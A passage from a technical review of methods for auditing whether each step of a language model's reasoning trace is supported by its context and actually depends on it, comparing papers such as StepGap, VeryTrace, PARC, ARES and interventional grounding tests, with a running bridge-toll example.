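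Accepting every defect that any juror found worked much better, and deliberation beat it in only four of six juries. Most of the improvement therefore comes from collecting independent opinions. Deliberation mainly removes duplicates and settles disagreements, which helps anyone reading the result.

The benchmarks test only whether the jury found the right steps, not whether its explanations and severity ratings are accurate. Some indirect evidence suggests that the explanations help. A model that retried 877 flagged solutions to competition problems got 76.2% right when it received the explanations and severity ratings, and 71.2% when it received only the step numbers.

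All this concerns mathematical correctness, and I expect a smaller benefit for grounding. Extra jurors help when each misses different errors, but not when all of them are likely to accept the same unsupported claim, which could happen with a toll from the first day.

### Naming the gap and its repair

Labeling a step only as "unsupported" leaves open how to fix it. In *StepGap*, published in May 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues combine a language model and an NLI model in a decision tree to name each gap and a way to repair it. They designed the method for models that search for evidence as they reason, so each step can come with its own search results.

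| Stage | Question | Label if the step fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language model | Does the step address the right subject and relation? | Contradicted claim | Retract |
| B, language model | If the step says the answer can't be determined, is that so? | Contradicted claim | Retract |
| C, language model | Is the evidence about the right subject? | Irrelevant evidence | Search again |
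| D, NLI model | Does a quotation from the evidence entail the claim? | Contradicted claim or missing bridge | Retract or search for the missing link |
| E, NLI model | If there is no quotation for a final answer, does earlier evidence entail it? | Irrelevant evidence | Search again |

A step leaves the tree as soon as it gets a label. If the three sentences about the bridge were the search results, T2 would pass the first two stages. Stage C would find the quotation "The bridge opened in 1931", and stage D would label the pair neutral. That would make T2 a "missing bridge", the paper's name for a missing link. The repair would be to search for the year the toll began, which is more useful than just rejecting the step.

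The tree can still pass an unsupported intermediate step. If stage C finds evidence about the right subject but no relevant quotation, an intermediate step passes as having no gap, while a final answer goes on to stage E. An intermediate step that said "A local engineer designed the bridge" could pass because the evidence never mentions the designer.

On 181 human-labelled steps from 82 questions, StepGap reached an F1 of 72.0, compared with 70.1 for a version that used a language model at every stage and 61.7 for an NLI model alone. The 95% intervals for the first two largely overlap (65.6 to 77.8 and 63.5 to 76.2), and Ji and colleagues accept that they can't claim a better score. They argue that their design is sounder because removing any stage lowered its F1, while three of four removals from the language-model version raised it. But those three gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points, too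 small to rely on with 181 steps.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because annotators found a gap in 59% of the steps, and a checker that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 74 (2 × 0.59 / 1.59). StepGap does better than chance at picking out steps with gaps, since 71% of the steps it flagged had one, compared with 59% of all steps. Ji and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy of 60.6% for StepGap and 44.4% for the language-model version, where chance is 50%. The 44.4% can't be right for these steps, because 69% of that version's flags were correct, well above the 59% expected by chance.

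The evidence is weakest for the missing-bridge label. The test set contains only nine cases of it, and the annotators' agreement on the label was low (κ = 0.43).

Ji and colleagues also used the labels as a training reward, with extra credit for making the right repair. Qwen2.5-7B's share of exactly correct answers rose from 32.1% to 35.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 28.1% to 25.4% with the same settings.

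### Translating the step into code

Where a step involves a calculation, a program can check it more reliably than a language model can. *VeryTrace*, from June 2026, treats a trace as a series of changes to a state, which is a list of variables and their values:

σₜ(typeₜ, sₜ, Pₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, φₜ₊₁)

Step σₜ takes the current state sₜ and its premises Pₜ and produces a new state and a new claim φₜ₊₁. The step's type determines the check. A program runs each "compute" step and compares the result with the declared state. An "assume" step must declare a premise from the problem. A "deduce" step names a rule, such as "if x = y and y = z, then x = z", and a language model judges it when code can't. A "conclude" step states the answer. The program also confirms that every premise exists by the time a step uses it, and it can test conditions that must hold throughout, such as that a robot never enters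 a forbidden square.

In a simplified notation, the bridge trace might become:

```
facts:    opened = 1931, closed = 1968, reopened = 1970
assume:   toll_began = opened
compute:  years = closed - toll_began     -> 37
conclude: 37
```

The subtraction is correct, but the second line fails because the facts don't include a starting date for the toll. The system sends such errors, with the step's location, back to the original model for correction. *VeryTrace* reports that this loop improved final answers in competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships. That improvement doesn't show how often the verdicts on single steps were right.

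The program checks only the translation, which is written by a language model that can make mistakes. A translator that has seen the trace may leave out a condition from the problem because the trace violates it, and the bad step will then pass. *VeryTrace* therefore uses one model to extract the facts and conditions from the problem without seeing the trace, and then a second model to translate the trace.

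This removes one source of error, but others remain. The first model may also list background assumptions that the problem only implies, such as that moving north increases a robot's y-coordinate. If it listed "A toll begins when a bridge opens", the second line above would pass. The second model could correct an arithmetic slip while translating it, or drop T5 because no calculation uses it. A mistranslation that makes a bad step pass is less likely to be found than one that makes a good step fail, because only a failure gives someone a reason to check.

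## How do separate checks add up to a verdict on each step?

T4 passes its local check because the 37 years follow from T2 and T3, but T2 has no support. To judge T4, an auditor therefore has to combine the result of T4's local check with the verdicts on T2 and T3.

### Averages and weakest links

The simplest way to combine local verdicts is to average them, but a high average can hide an unsupported step that later steps depend on. Suppose the third step of a 30-step trace contains an invented date, and every later step follows correctly from the one before it. Then 29 of the 30 local checks pass, for a score of 97%, although only the first two steps are grounded.

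*LlamaV-o1* (2025), which introduces a model that reasons step by step about images, raises this objection against reference-free scores such as those of Golovneva and colleagues. A small error can disrupt the rest of a chain and still leave it with a high score. The paper instead uses GPT-4o to compare each response with a reference chain that people have checked. This makes the error easier to identify, but the score is still an average, so a response that matches 29 of 30 reference steps can still score well. Giving each step its own verdict answers the objection, provided each verdict takes account of the step's premises. In the 30-step example, the auditor would report 28 failures, starting at the third step.

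Another option is to score a chain by its worst step. Jacovi and colleagues' title compares a chain of thought to a physical chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far to trust evaluation scores, recommends using the minimum score as the conservative choice when each component depends on another. If a checker scores T2 at 0.2, T3 at 1 and T4 at 0.95, the mean is 0.72, the minimum is 0.2 and the product is 0.19.

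The minimum is more conservative than an average, but it can still overstate the chance that every step is sound. If ten steps each have an independent 90% chance of being sound, the minimum is 90%, but the chance that all ten are sound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The minimum is the highest value this chance can take, however the errors are related.

The rule for combining step scores seems to matter little when choosing between whole solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), which trains a model to score the steps of mathematical solutions, compared four rules. Taking the best step's score worked badly, and the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The paper adopted the minimum anyway because a single error invalidates a proof. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found only small differences in accuracy between the product, the minimum and the mean. But both experiments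 measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer, so they don't show which rule best reveals an unsupported step.

None of these rules accounts for which steps depend on which. Even if the context confirmed T2, the minimum for the bridge trace would still be low because of T5, the claim about the building loan, even though the answer doesn't use that claim.

### PARC: following the premise links

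PARC, the method from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, accounts for these dependencies. It labels a step an accumulation error if the step is sound but has an incorrect premise. A step counts as correct only if its premises are also correct, so any later sound step that relies on an accumulation error gets the same label.

If the checker has flagged T2, T4 and the final answer that rests on it both count as accumulation errors, while T3 stays correct. Most earlier work discarded every step after the first mistake, which would have thrown out T3 too. The separate label also shows where a repair is needed. If someone finds a source for T2, then T4 and the answer no longer count as errors, and their wording doesn't have to change.

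However, PARC's own checks might not flag T2, because it contains no calculation and contradicts nothing. For a grounding audit, the local check has to test whether a step is supported.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has no separate label for inherited errors. It marks any step that uses an earlier error to advance the argument as incorrect, and gives it the same error type as the original. For example, if a trace wrongly reports a dog's bark and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps count as errors about what is in the recording. Under this rule, T4 would be marked as resting on an invented fact, which is more informative than just "incorrect". But a step that only restates an earlier error counts as correct, so in a grounding audit, a summary that repeated T2 would pass.

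The program that follows PARC's links can be only as accurate as the checker's verdicts on individual steps. Even with premises taken from the test labels, PARC correctly labelled only 55.6% of accumulation errors in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers with Llama 3.1 70B as the checker, and 41.8% with GPT-4o. In the other cases, the checker either missed the original error or reported the inherited error as new.

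False alarms spread in the same way. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, a sound step that depends on ten others is correctly labeled sound only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹).

PARC also keeps only one set of premises for each step. If the checker wrongly rejected T3, T4 would inherit the error, even though T4 could take the closing date directly from the context.

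### ARES: keeping each claim with some probability

A checker is often unsure whether a step has support, and PARC's labels have no room for that. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, carry the uncertainty forward with a method called ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability). ARES goes through the trace many times and builds up a set of accepted claims on each run:

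1. The set starts with the claims in the context. A program includes each one with a fixed probability, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. An entailment model scores the next claim in the trace from 0 to 1, using only the claims in the set.
3. The program adds the claim to the set with a probability equal to that score, and otherwise drops it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the end of the trace.

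A claim's final score is its average score over all the runs. Once a run drops a claim, later claims in that run cannot use it as support.

In symbols, let α be a possible set of accepted claims before claim cₖ, and let E(α, cₖ) be the entailment model's score. The final score is

τₖ = Σ_α Pr(α) · E(α, cₖ)

and the probabilities of the sets follow a recursion:

Pr(α, with cₖ added) = Pr(α) · E(α, cₖ)

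Pr(α, with cₖ dropped) = Pr(α) · (1 − E(α, cₖ))

Here is T4 as an example. Suppose T2 has a probability of 0.2 and the program always keeps T3 and the context.

| T2 | Probability | T4's entailment score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Dropped | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to 0.27. A check of T4 against T2 and T3 alone would have given 0.95.

### How many runs are enough?

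With three context claims, the exact sum for the tenth step has 2¹² terms, or 4,096, and each further step doubles the number. That is why ARES samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of N independent scores between 0 and 1 misses its true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For m steps, the chance that at least one average misses is at most m times as large. To keep that chance below δ, one needs

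N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For a 95% chance that all ten estimates in a ten-step trace are off by at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), this gives 300 runs. Each run scores ten steps, so the audit can take up to 3,000 entailment checks. A 100-step trace needs only 415 runs, because the number of steps, m, is inside the logarithm. Cutting ε to 0.05 raises the number of runs for ten steps to about 1,200.

In practice, the same claim often recurs with the same accepted set, so the program can reuse the score. You et al. report that ARES needed between 3% and 31% of the number of samples given by the bound. With 17 runs per ten-step trace instead of 265, its macro-F1 fell from 64.0 to 59.5 on one benchmark and from 70.8 to 68.7 on another, but hardly changed on two synthetic benchmarks.

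The guarantee ensures only that the average over the runs is close to τₖ, which is itself calculated from the entailment model's scores. If the model gives T2 a score of 1 because bridges often charge tolls from the start, T4 gets 0.95, and more runs would only make that figure more precise. You and colleagues accept that their method can improve only on entailment models that already judge entailment correctly.

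The scale used for those scores also matters in a grounding audit, where a claim without support should score close to 0. The entailment model chose one of seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the middle label, "neutral", became 0.5. A neutral verdict on T2 would therefore keep it in half the runs and raise T4's score from 0.27 to about 0.53.

Repetition can raise a score too. Suppose the trace states T4's claim a second time, and the repeat scores 1 whenever the first statement is in the accepted set. In runs that dropped the first statement, the second can still be accepted, so its score is 0.35 instead of 0.27. The tenth statement of the same claim would score 0.72. This matters in practice because reasoning models often recheck their answers. Merging repeated claims before the audit would prevent the increase, and so would an entailment model that gave unsupported claims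 exactly 0.

### How well does ARES work?

To turn scores into verdicts, You and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a set of labelled traces. ARES therefore needs some labelled steps similar to those it judges, but no answer key for the trace it is judging.

They tested ARES on two existing benchmarks, DeltaBench and PRMBench, and two they built, ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes. PRMBench pairs mathematical solutions with altered versions that contain errors. In ClaimTrees, a trace applies abstract rules such as "AZ → DG" one after another, but one of the rules is missing from the context, so the step that uses it and every later step are unsound. CaptainCookRecipes does the same with recipes and a missing ingredient. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for ARES, for entailment checks that used all the earlier claims or only the context, and for a direct judge that labelled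 the whole chain at once.

| Benchmark | Model | ARES | All earlier claims | Context only | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 64.3 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 64.1 | 53.0 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 69.9 | 59.4 | 38.1 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 49.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
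| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 72.3 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 42.8 | 58.9 | 53.0 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

On PRMBench, the direct judge effectively tied with ARES when both used GPT-4o-mini and did better when both used Qwen3-4B. The paper's text describes ARES as the best with GPT-4o-mini, but its results put the judge ahead by 0.3 points. The paper's headline figure of 72.1% is the average of the four GPT-4o-mini results, while the average for Qwen3-4B is about 59%.

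Nearly all of ARES's advantage comes from the two synthetic benchmarks. In three of four comparisons on the existing benchmarks, it scored about the same as an entailment check that used all the earlier claims. You et al. explain that errors in those benchmarks rarely spread, and that annotators didn't always mark the ones that did.

Where errors do spread, the difference between ARES and the direct judge is large. In one ClaimTrees example, a trace correctly derives AZ, then uses a rule "AZ → SG" that isn't in the context, then applies the genuine rule "SG → C6". The direct judge rejected the invented rule but accepted the next step, because that step follows from SG. ARES scored both steps at 0. The direct judge's macro-F1 fell from 80.3 on chains of five steps to 38.5 on chains of 50, while a version of ARES that always kept the whole context scored 87.3 and 89.0.

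An omelette recipe shows how strict this can be. The ingredient list lacked cilantro, so the benchmark counted chopping the cilantro as unsound, along with every later step, including beating the eggs and heating the oil. The direct judge passed every step, while ARES classified them all correctly. A cook would leave out the cilantro and carry on, so the benchmark's verdict is right only because its rules make each step depend on the ones before it. An auditor working from ordinary prose would first have to find out whether the steps depend on each other in this way.

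The probabilities may account for little of the gain. If the entailment model answers only yes or no and the program keeps the whole context, every run gives the same result, so one is enough. On ClaimTrees, this version scored 89.1 with five steps and 88.6 with 50. For clear-cut logic, ten checks can therefore replace 3,000. You and colleagues caution that this may not hold when entailment is ambiguous, as it is with T2.

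They also used the scores to choose between the original and the altered version of PRMBench solutions. When they averaged the scores over all steps, ARES picked the original 73% of the time and the check with all earlier claims picked it 79% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The two versions largely match apart from the error and its effects, so even an average can reveal the error. When they used only the last step's score, ARES fell to 66% and the other check to 24%. Random choice would give 50%, so the 24% probably reflects ties counted as failures. The last step often follows from what comes just before it in both versions, in which case a local check gives both the same score.

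### The hypergraph search: any one set, every member

Kohli and colleagues look for a complete route from a segment back to the context. They start with the four-way labels on the links from sets of one or two earlier segments. These links form a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can start from several points.

A program first removes neutral links, which provide no support, and keeps contradictions as evidence against their target. It then compares each pair of premises with each premise alone. It keeps the pair of T2 and T3 because neither alone establishes the 37 years. It drops the pair of T1 and the context as redundant because the context alone establishes T3. If adding a premise weakens a link that was strong without it, the program flags the target as unstable.

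The program then searches backwards from each segment. A segment is grounded if it has at least one premise set whose members are all grounded, and the program checks each member the same way. A branch succeeds when it reaches the context. The search tries entailment before implied support, then closer premises before distant ones, then smaller sets before larger ones.

Each segment ends up with one of three labels:

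- SUPPORTED means that at least one complete route leads back to the context.
- UNSUPPORTED means that the segment has support links, but every route through them fails.
- ORPHAN means that the segment has no usable support link at all.

ORPHAN marks a claim that enters without support, and UNSUPPORTED marks what depends on it, much like PARC's distinction between a step's own error and an accumulation error. The program also fails any segment for which it has found a contradiction. In Kohli and colleagues' description, the contradicting segment doesn't have to be grounded. In a trace that reads "It closed in 1986. No, 1968", the program could therefore fail the correction because the mistake contradicts it.

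The bridge trace shows how much can depend on one local label. The previous section treated the link from the context to T2 as neutral, though it is arguably implied. The next table shows the search results with the link labeled neutral and then implied, with every other label unchanged and the answer included as a final segment.

| Segment | T2 neutral | T2 implied |
|---|---|---|
| T2, toll from the first day | ORPHAN | SUPPORTED |
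| T3, closed in 1968 | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
| T4, 37 years | UNSUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
| T5, loan repaid | ORPHAN | ORPHAN |
| Answer, 37 years | UNSUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |

With the neutral label, the search for T4 finds two possible sets: T2 with T3, and T2 with the context, which also gives the closing date. Both fail because they contain T2, which nothing supports. The answer relies on T4, so it fails too. With the implied label, T2 traces back to the context in one step, so T2, T4 and the answer all pass.

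The final label doesn't show how weak the route was. Suppose each of five segments in a row is only implied by the one before. The search marks all five SUPPORTED. If each link had an entailment score of 0.8 with its premise and 0 without it, ARES would give the fifth segment 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An auditor who uses the search could report the number of implied links on the best route, so that readers know the 37 years depend on a guess about T2.

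### What the search costs

Adding up the k(k + 1)/2 premise sets of each segment with k predecessors gives, for n segments including the context,

n(n − 1)(n + 1)/6

checks before pruning. That is 120 checks for nine segments, about the length of the medical traces that Kohli and colleagues audited, and 166,650 for 100. The mathematical traces that Lee and colleagues studied averaged about 456 segments and would need about 16 million checks each.

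The next table compares how many language model queries the three procedures use. The PARC figures assume one query to find a step's premises and two to check the step. The ARES figures are upper limits for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Procedure | 10 steps and the context | 99 steps and the context |
|---|---|---|
| PARC | 30 | 297 |
| ARES | 3,000 | 41,085 |
| Hypergraph search | 220 | 166,650 |

The search takes much less compute than ARES on short traces but more on long ones. An auditor could reduce the compute by skipping pairs of segments that seem unrelated, at the risk of missing a link.

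Having more sets also creates more chances for a false pass. If the language model wrongly labels 2% of unsupportive sets as support, and its mistakes are independent, then a step with ten unsupportive sets, the number T4 has, will get at least one false support label 18% of the time. A segment with 29 predecessors has 435 sets and would almost certainly get at least one false link. Such a link does harm only if its premises are grounded, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but one wrong support label in the search can still pass an unsound step. PARC has the opposite problem, because one false alarm can fail a sound step.

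### The distance filter

Kohli and colleagues guard against such links with a filter. They argue that implied support between distant segments often reflects a shared topic rather than a reason, so the program drops an implied link if its nearest premise is too far from the target. For a target in position j and a set of premises P, the distance is

d_min = j − (position of the latest premise in P)

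and the program drops the link if d_min ≥ 3. Entailment is exempt.

The rule makes sense for the model's own remarks, but as published it also appears to apply to the context, which is always segment 1. Segments 2 and 3 are close enough to the context to rest on it by implied support. Later segments are at least 3 positions away, so they apparently can't rest on the context alone unless it entails them. In the bridge trace, T2 is segment 3, after T1. Adding a sentence before it, such as "Let me reread the question", would make it segment 4, and the program would drop the implied link from the context to T2, although neither text had changed.

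A pair made up of the context and a nearby segment could still avoid removal, because only the nearest premise counts. But the program may remove some of these pairs too, because the nearby segment must itself be grounded and another pruning rule handles repeated weak support conservatively.

The varicocele case in the paper's appendix fits this reading. The search found support for segments 2, 3 and 4 and for none of the six after them. The link from the context to segment 4 was kept at a distance of exactly 3, so it was presumably labelled entailment. Segment 5 was the argument that an emergency was unlikely because the pain was mild and the patient had no fever or blood in the urine. The physicians accepted it, but the search marked it ORPHAN. It seems a typical case of a conclusion that the notes make plausible without proving. Segment 8, the recommendation for reassurance and monitoring,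 had a link from segments 4 and 5 together, so it failed because segment 5 did. The physicians considered that recommendation wrong, but for a clinical reason unrelated to the missing link.

This may partly explain why ORPHAN is so common in the medical traces. Of their 305 segments, 225 (74%) are in position 4 or later. The share is similar in the mathematical traces, at about 78%, but mathematical steps rely more on entailment, which the filter doesn't affect. Kohli and colleagues instead attribute it to models introducing plausible claims about patients without tying them to the case. Both explanations could be true, and the single case can't distinguish between them, because the search would also mark segment 5 ORPHAN if the language model had labelled its links neutral.

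Rerunning the search on the existing labels with the context exempt from the filter would show how much the filter contributes, and would require no new language model queries. Kohli and colleagues mention testing the distance threshold but don't report the results.

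## Does a step really depend on the evidence it cites?

When a step passes its local check, the evidence supports it, but the model might have written the step without that evidence. For example, the context fully supports T3, "It closed for repairs in 1968." But if the bridge is famous, the model may have learned the date in training and would have written T3 anyway. T2 may be the reverse case. If someone changed the opening date in the context to 1935, the model would probably write that the bridge "opened in 1935 and charged a toll from the first day". The toll's starting date would then depend on the context, even though the context doesn't support it.

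Comparing texts tests support. To test dependence, an auditor has to change the input and run the model again.

### Replacing a word in a premise

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, tests dependence by replacing one word in a premise with an invented one. The problems come from ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories. A short one might read:

> Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus.

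The model should conclude first that Alex is a tumpus and then that Alex is a rompus. For each premise, the auditor takes the category it assigns (its target predicate), adds "zq" to the front of that word in all the premises, and reruns the model. A model that reasons correctly should give these results:

| Premise tested | New word | First conclusion | Second conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wumpus is a tumpus | zqtumpus | Alex is a zqtumpus | Alex is a rompus |
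| Every tumpus is a rompus | zqrompus | Alex is a tumpus | Alex is a zqrompus |
| Alex is a wumpus | zqwumpus | Alex is a tumpus | Alex is a rompus |

A program reduces each conclusion to a standard form, such as is(Alex, tumpus), so that differences in phrasing don't count. A step depends on a premise if its conclusion changes when the auditor replaces a word in the premise to alter its meaning, but not when the auditor only rephrases the premise, for instance from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y".

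The last row shows a dependence that the test misses. The first conclusion needs the premise that Alex is a wumpus, but renaming wumpuses everywhere leaves the argument intact, so neither conclusion changes. Nakamura also tries replacing the word only in the premise under test. This breaks the chain of reasoning and reveals the dependence, but it also changes later steps, so a filter discards a change in a step if the previous step changed too.

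Nakamura ran the test on 50 puzzles with GPT-4o. Each puzzle comes with a proof that lists what every step needs. Scoring the test against these proofs gives the following percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 22.6 | 71.5 | 34.3 |
| Plain comparison of wording | 80.1 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Word replaced in all premises | 79.4 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
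| Both kinds of replacement, with the filter | 75.6 | 89.5 | 81.9 |

The first method is a weak baseline because it never changes the input, so it can't isolate the premise a step uses and lists them all. The plain comparison of wording comes much closer to the main test, and its score lies within the main test's 95% interval (76.0 to 85.2). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two were nearly equal, at 87.4 and 87.2. The standard forms add little on text this regular. The scores leave out results that the program couldn't interpret, and counting those against the main test lowers its F1 with GPT-4o to 70.3.

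Nakamura also reports that 66% of correctly solved puzzles had at least one step that didn't respond to a premise it needed, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". But all of these cases involve premises like "Alex is a wumpus", and the test can't detect whether a step depends on a premise of that kind. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 49 puzzles out of 50. These results therefore reflect the test's limitations more than either model's reasoning. An earlier workshop abstract of *Interventional Grounding Audits* gave 28% instead of 66%, before Nakamura corrected errors in how the program made the replacements and matched steps to the proofs.

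The test is easy on ProntoQA for three reasons that don't apply to ordinary documents: a model can't know facts about invented categories, no premise repeats another, and the steps are simple enough for a program to read.

A deeper limit of the scoring is that the proofs list support, meaning the premises each step logically needs, and nobody knows which premises GPT-4o actually relied on. If GPT-4o had ignored one of those premises, the test would have been right to report no dependence, but the score would have counted a miss. The results show that the test can detect dependence when it matches what the logic requires, but not how well the test works when the two differ, which is the case the test is meant for.

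### Blanking the cited evidence

*Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the February 2026 paper on models that fail to report values they have already worked out, includes a different test. The model has to cite passages for each claim and can state a confidence, o. A separate verifier model then estimates the probability that the context entails the claim. It does this once with the full context (p₁) and once with the word REDACTED in place of the cited passages (p₀). The audit compares two quantities:

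observed = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)

required = KL(o ‖ p₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a claim that is either entailed or not, it is

KL(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

in bits. A step is under-supported if the observed value is smaller than the required one. Suppose the model states T2 with 90% confidence, and the cited sentence raises the verifier's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7:

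observed = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12

required = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

The sentence supplies less than a quarter of the evidence that the stated confidence calls for, so the audit flags T2.

The blanked run affects this verdict less than you might expect from the formula. When p₁ and o are both above p₀, the observed value falls short exactly when p₁ is below o. In the example, p₁ is 0.7 and o is 0.9, so the observed value falls short. One synthetic test in the paper, which used a fixed target of 0.75 instead of o, fits this pattern. No trace passed where p₁ averaged 0.73, and every trace passed where it averaged 0.84, regardless of how the researchers removed the evidence.

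A step can therefore pass when its citation adds almost nothing. With o = 0.9, p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.95, the step passes because it needs 0.02 bits and gets 0.07, even though the verifier's estimate was already high without the passage. An auditor who cares about dependence should report the observed bits as well as the verdict. The formula also gives the same 0.53 bits whether evidence moves the estimate from 0.5 down to 0.1 or up to 0.9, so the auditor needs a separate check for contradictions.

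The verifier estimates the claim's probability both with and without the passage, so a large drop when the passage is removed shows only that the verifier needed it to accept the claim. The model that wrote the claim may have produced it from memory. Testing whether that model needed the passage would require removing the passage and rerunning the model.

The paper reports how often traces that passed the audit had correct answers. The first row shows results for a lookup task with 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of filler between the evidence and the question. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark. Both used the 0.75 target.

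| Task and model | Traces that passed | Right answers, passed | Right answers, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, Mistral-7B | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
| QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

Traces that pass the audit are clearly more likely to have right answers. But on QuALITY the audit flagged many traces, including about 73% of those with right answers. Comparing audit results with final answers also doesn't show whether the verdicts on individual steps were correct, and the paper acknowledges that a model could write a valid-looking trace after choosing its answer.

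### Do citations show where a claim came from?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes the same problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system answers from documents it has retrieved. A model may already have an answer from its training and cite a document because the document matches that answer, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The document can fully support the claim without having contributed to it.

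Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether an answer depends on the passage it cites. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for it and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

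The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search for right answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the moved citations can be read another way, since the planted words are in the passage and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it is weaker evidence that the model hadn't used the Ledger article in the first place.

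### How reruns can mislead

GPT-4o's wording varied by chance between Nakamura's runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This variation caused 36 of the 39 false alarms. Those 36 were about 5% of the roughly 700 step–premise pairs with no dependence. Nakamura suggests running each test three times and taking the majority result.

A control run without the change matters too. In another version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for other sentences. The original answers had cited those passages every time, so the 79% to 90% citation rate in the new answers doesn't show that the planted words led the model to cite them.

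Repeated information causes the opposite error. If a photo caption also gives 1968 as the year the bridge closed, blanking one sentence won't change T3, even though T3 depends on the context. The same can happen within a trace. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On school mathematics problems, it changed for 8.8% of deletions with GPT-5.4 and 4.8% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 87.5% with o4-mini. They take low figures as a sign that the steps are decorative or interchangeable.

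Kimi-K2.5 answered 96% of the problems correctly with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting a sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Repetition may explain much of this, since a fact deleted from one sentence may still appear in another. An auditor can reduce the problem by removing every statement of a fact at once.

Prior knowledge makes dependence harder to test. If the model learned in training that the bridge closed in 1968, blanking the date in the evidence proves little, because the model can still supply it. Changing the date to 1986 is more informative, since a model that follows the context will write 1986 and one that relies on its training will write 1968. But this shows only which source the model follows when the two conflict. In the original run they agreed, so the model may have used either.

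A test can also overstate dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of lookups among made-up names, built so that changing one intermediate result should lead to a particular new answer. When they edited the written step, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When they instead left the text alone and changed the model's internal activations at that step, using values from a run with the other result, it gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. The edited text may have had more effect because the model could reread it. But changing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may come from the method of changing activations.

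### Justifications written after the answer

Suppose the context did confirm that the toll began when the bridge opened. A model might recall the figure of 37 years from a web page and then write T2, T3 and T4 to lead up to it. All three steps would pass a grounding audit and give a reader a sound argument for the answer. But the trace would lack process faithfulness, and a reader couldn't tell from it what the model would answer if the context gave a different closing date.

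*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" to mean that the answer is fixed before the written reasoning begins. The answer can also become fixed partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The answer often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the later steps left its probability unchanged.

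It is hard to tell from the text of a model's reasoning which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each point in their reasoning and measured how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry solution, a remark about a possible error in the setup had no effect, but a similar remark about the position of one point raised the share of reruns reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. The best untrained judge that read only the text scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given measurement noise. Du and colleagues note that a logically necessary step can show no effect, because the model would have worked it out on every rerun.

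Support and dependence can be measured together, as Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) do in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. A language model first identifies the earlier steps that each step logically needs. The researchers then measure how much the original model's predictions depend on those steps (D₂) and how much they depend on the rest of the earlier reasoning (D₁). The share of dependence outside the stated support is

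D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

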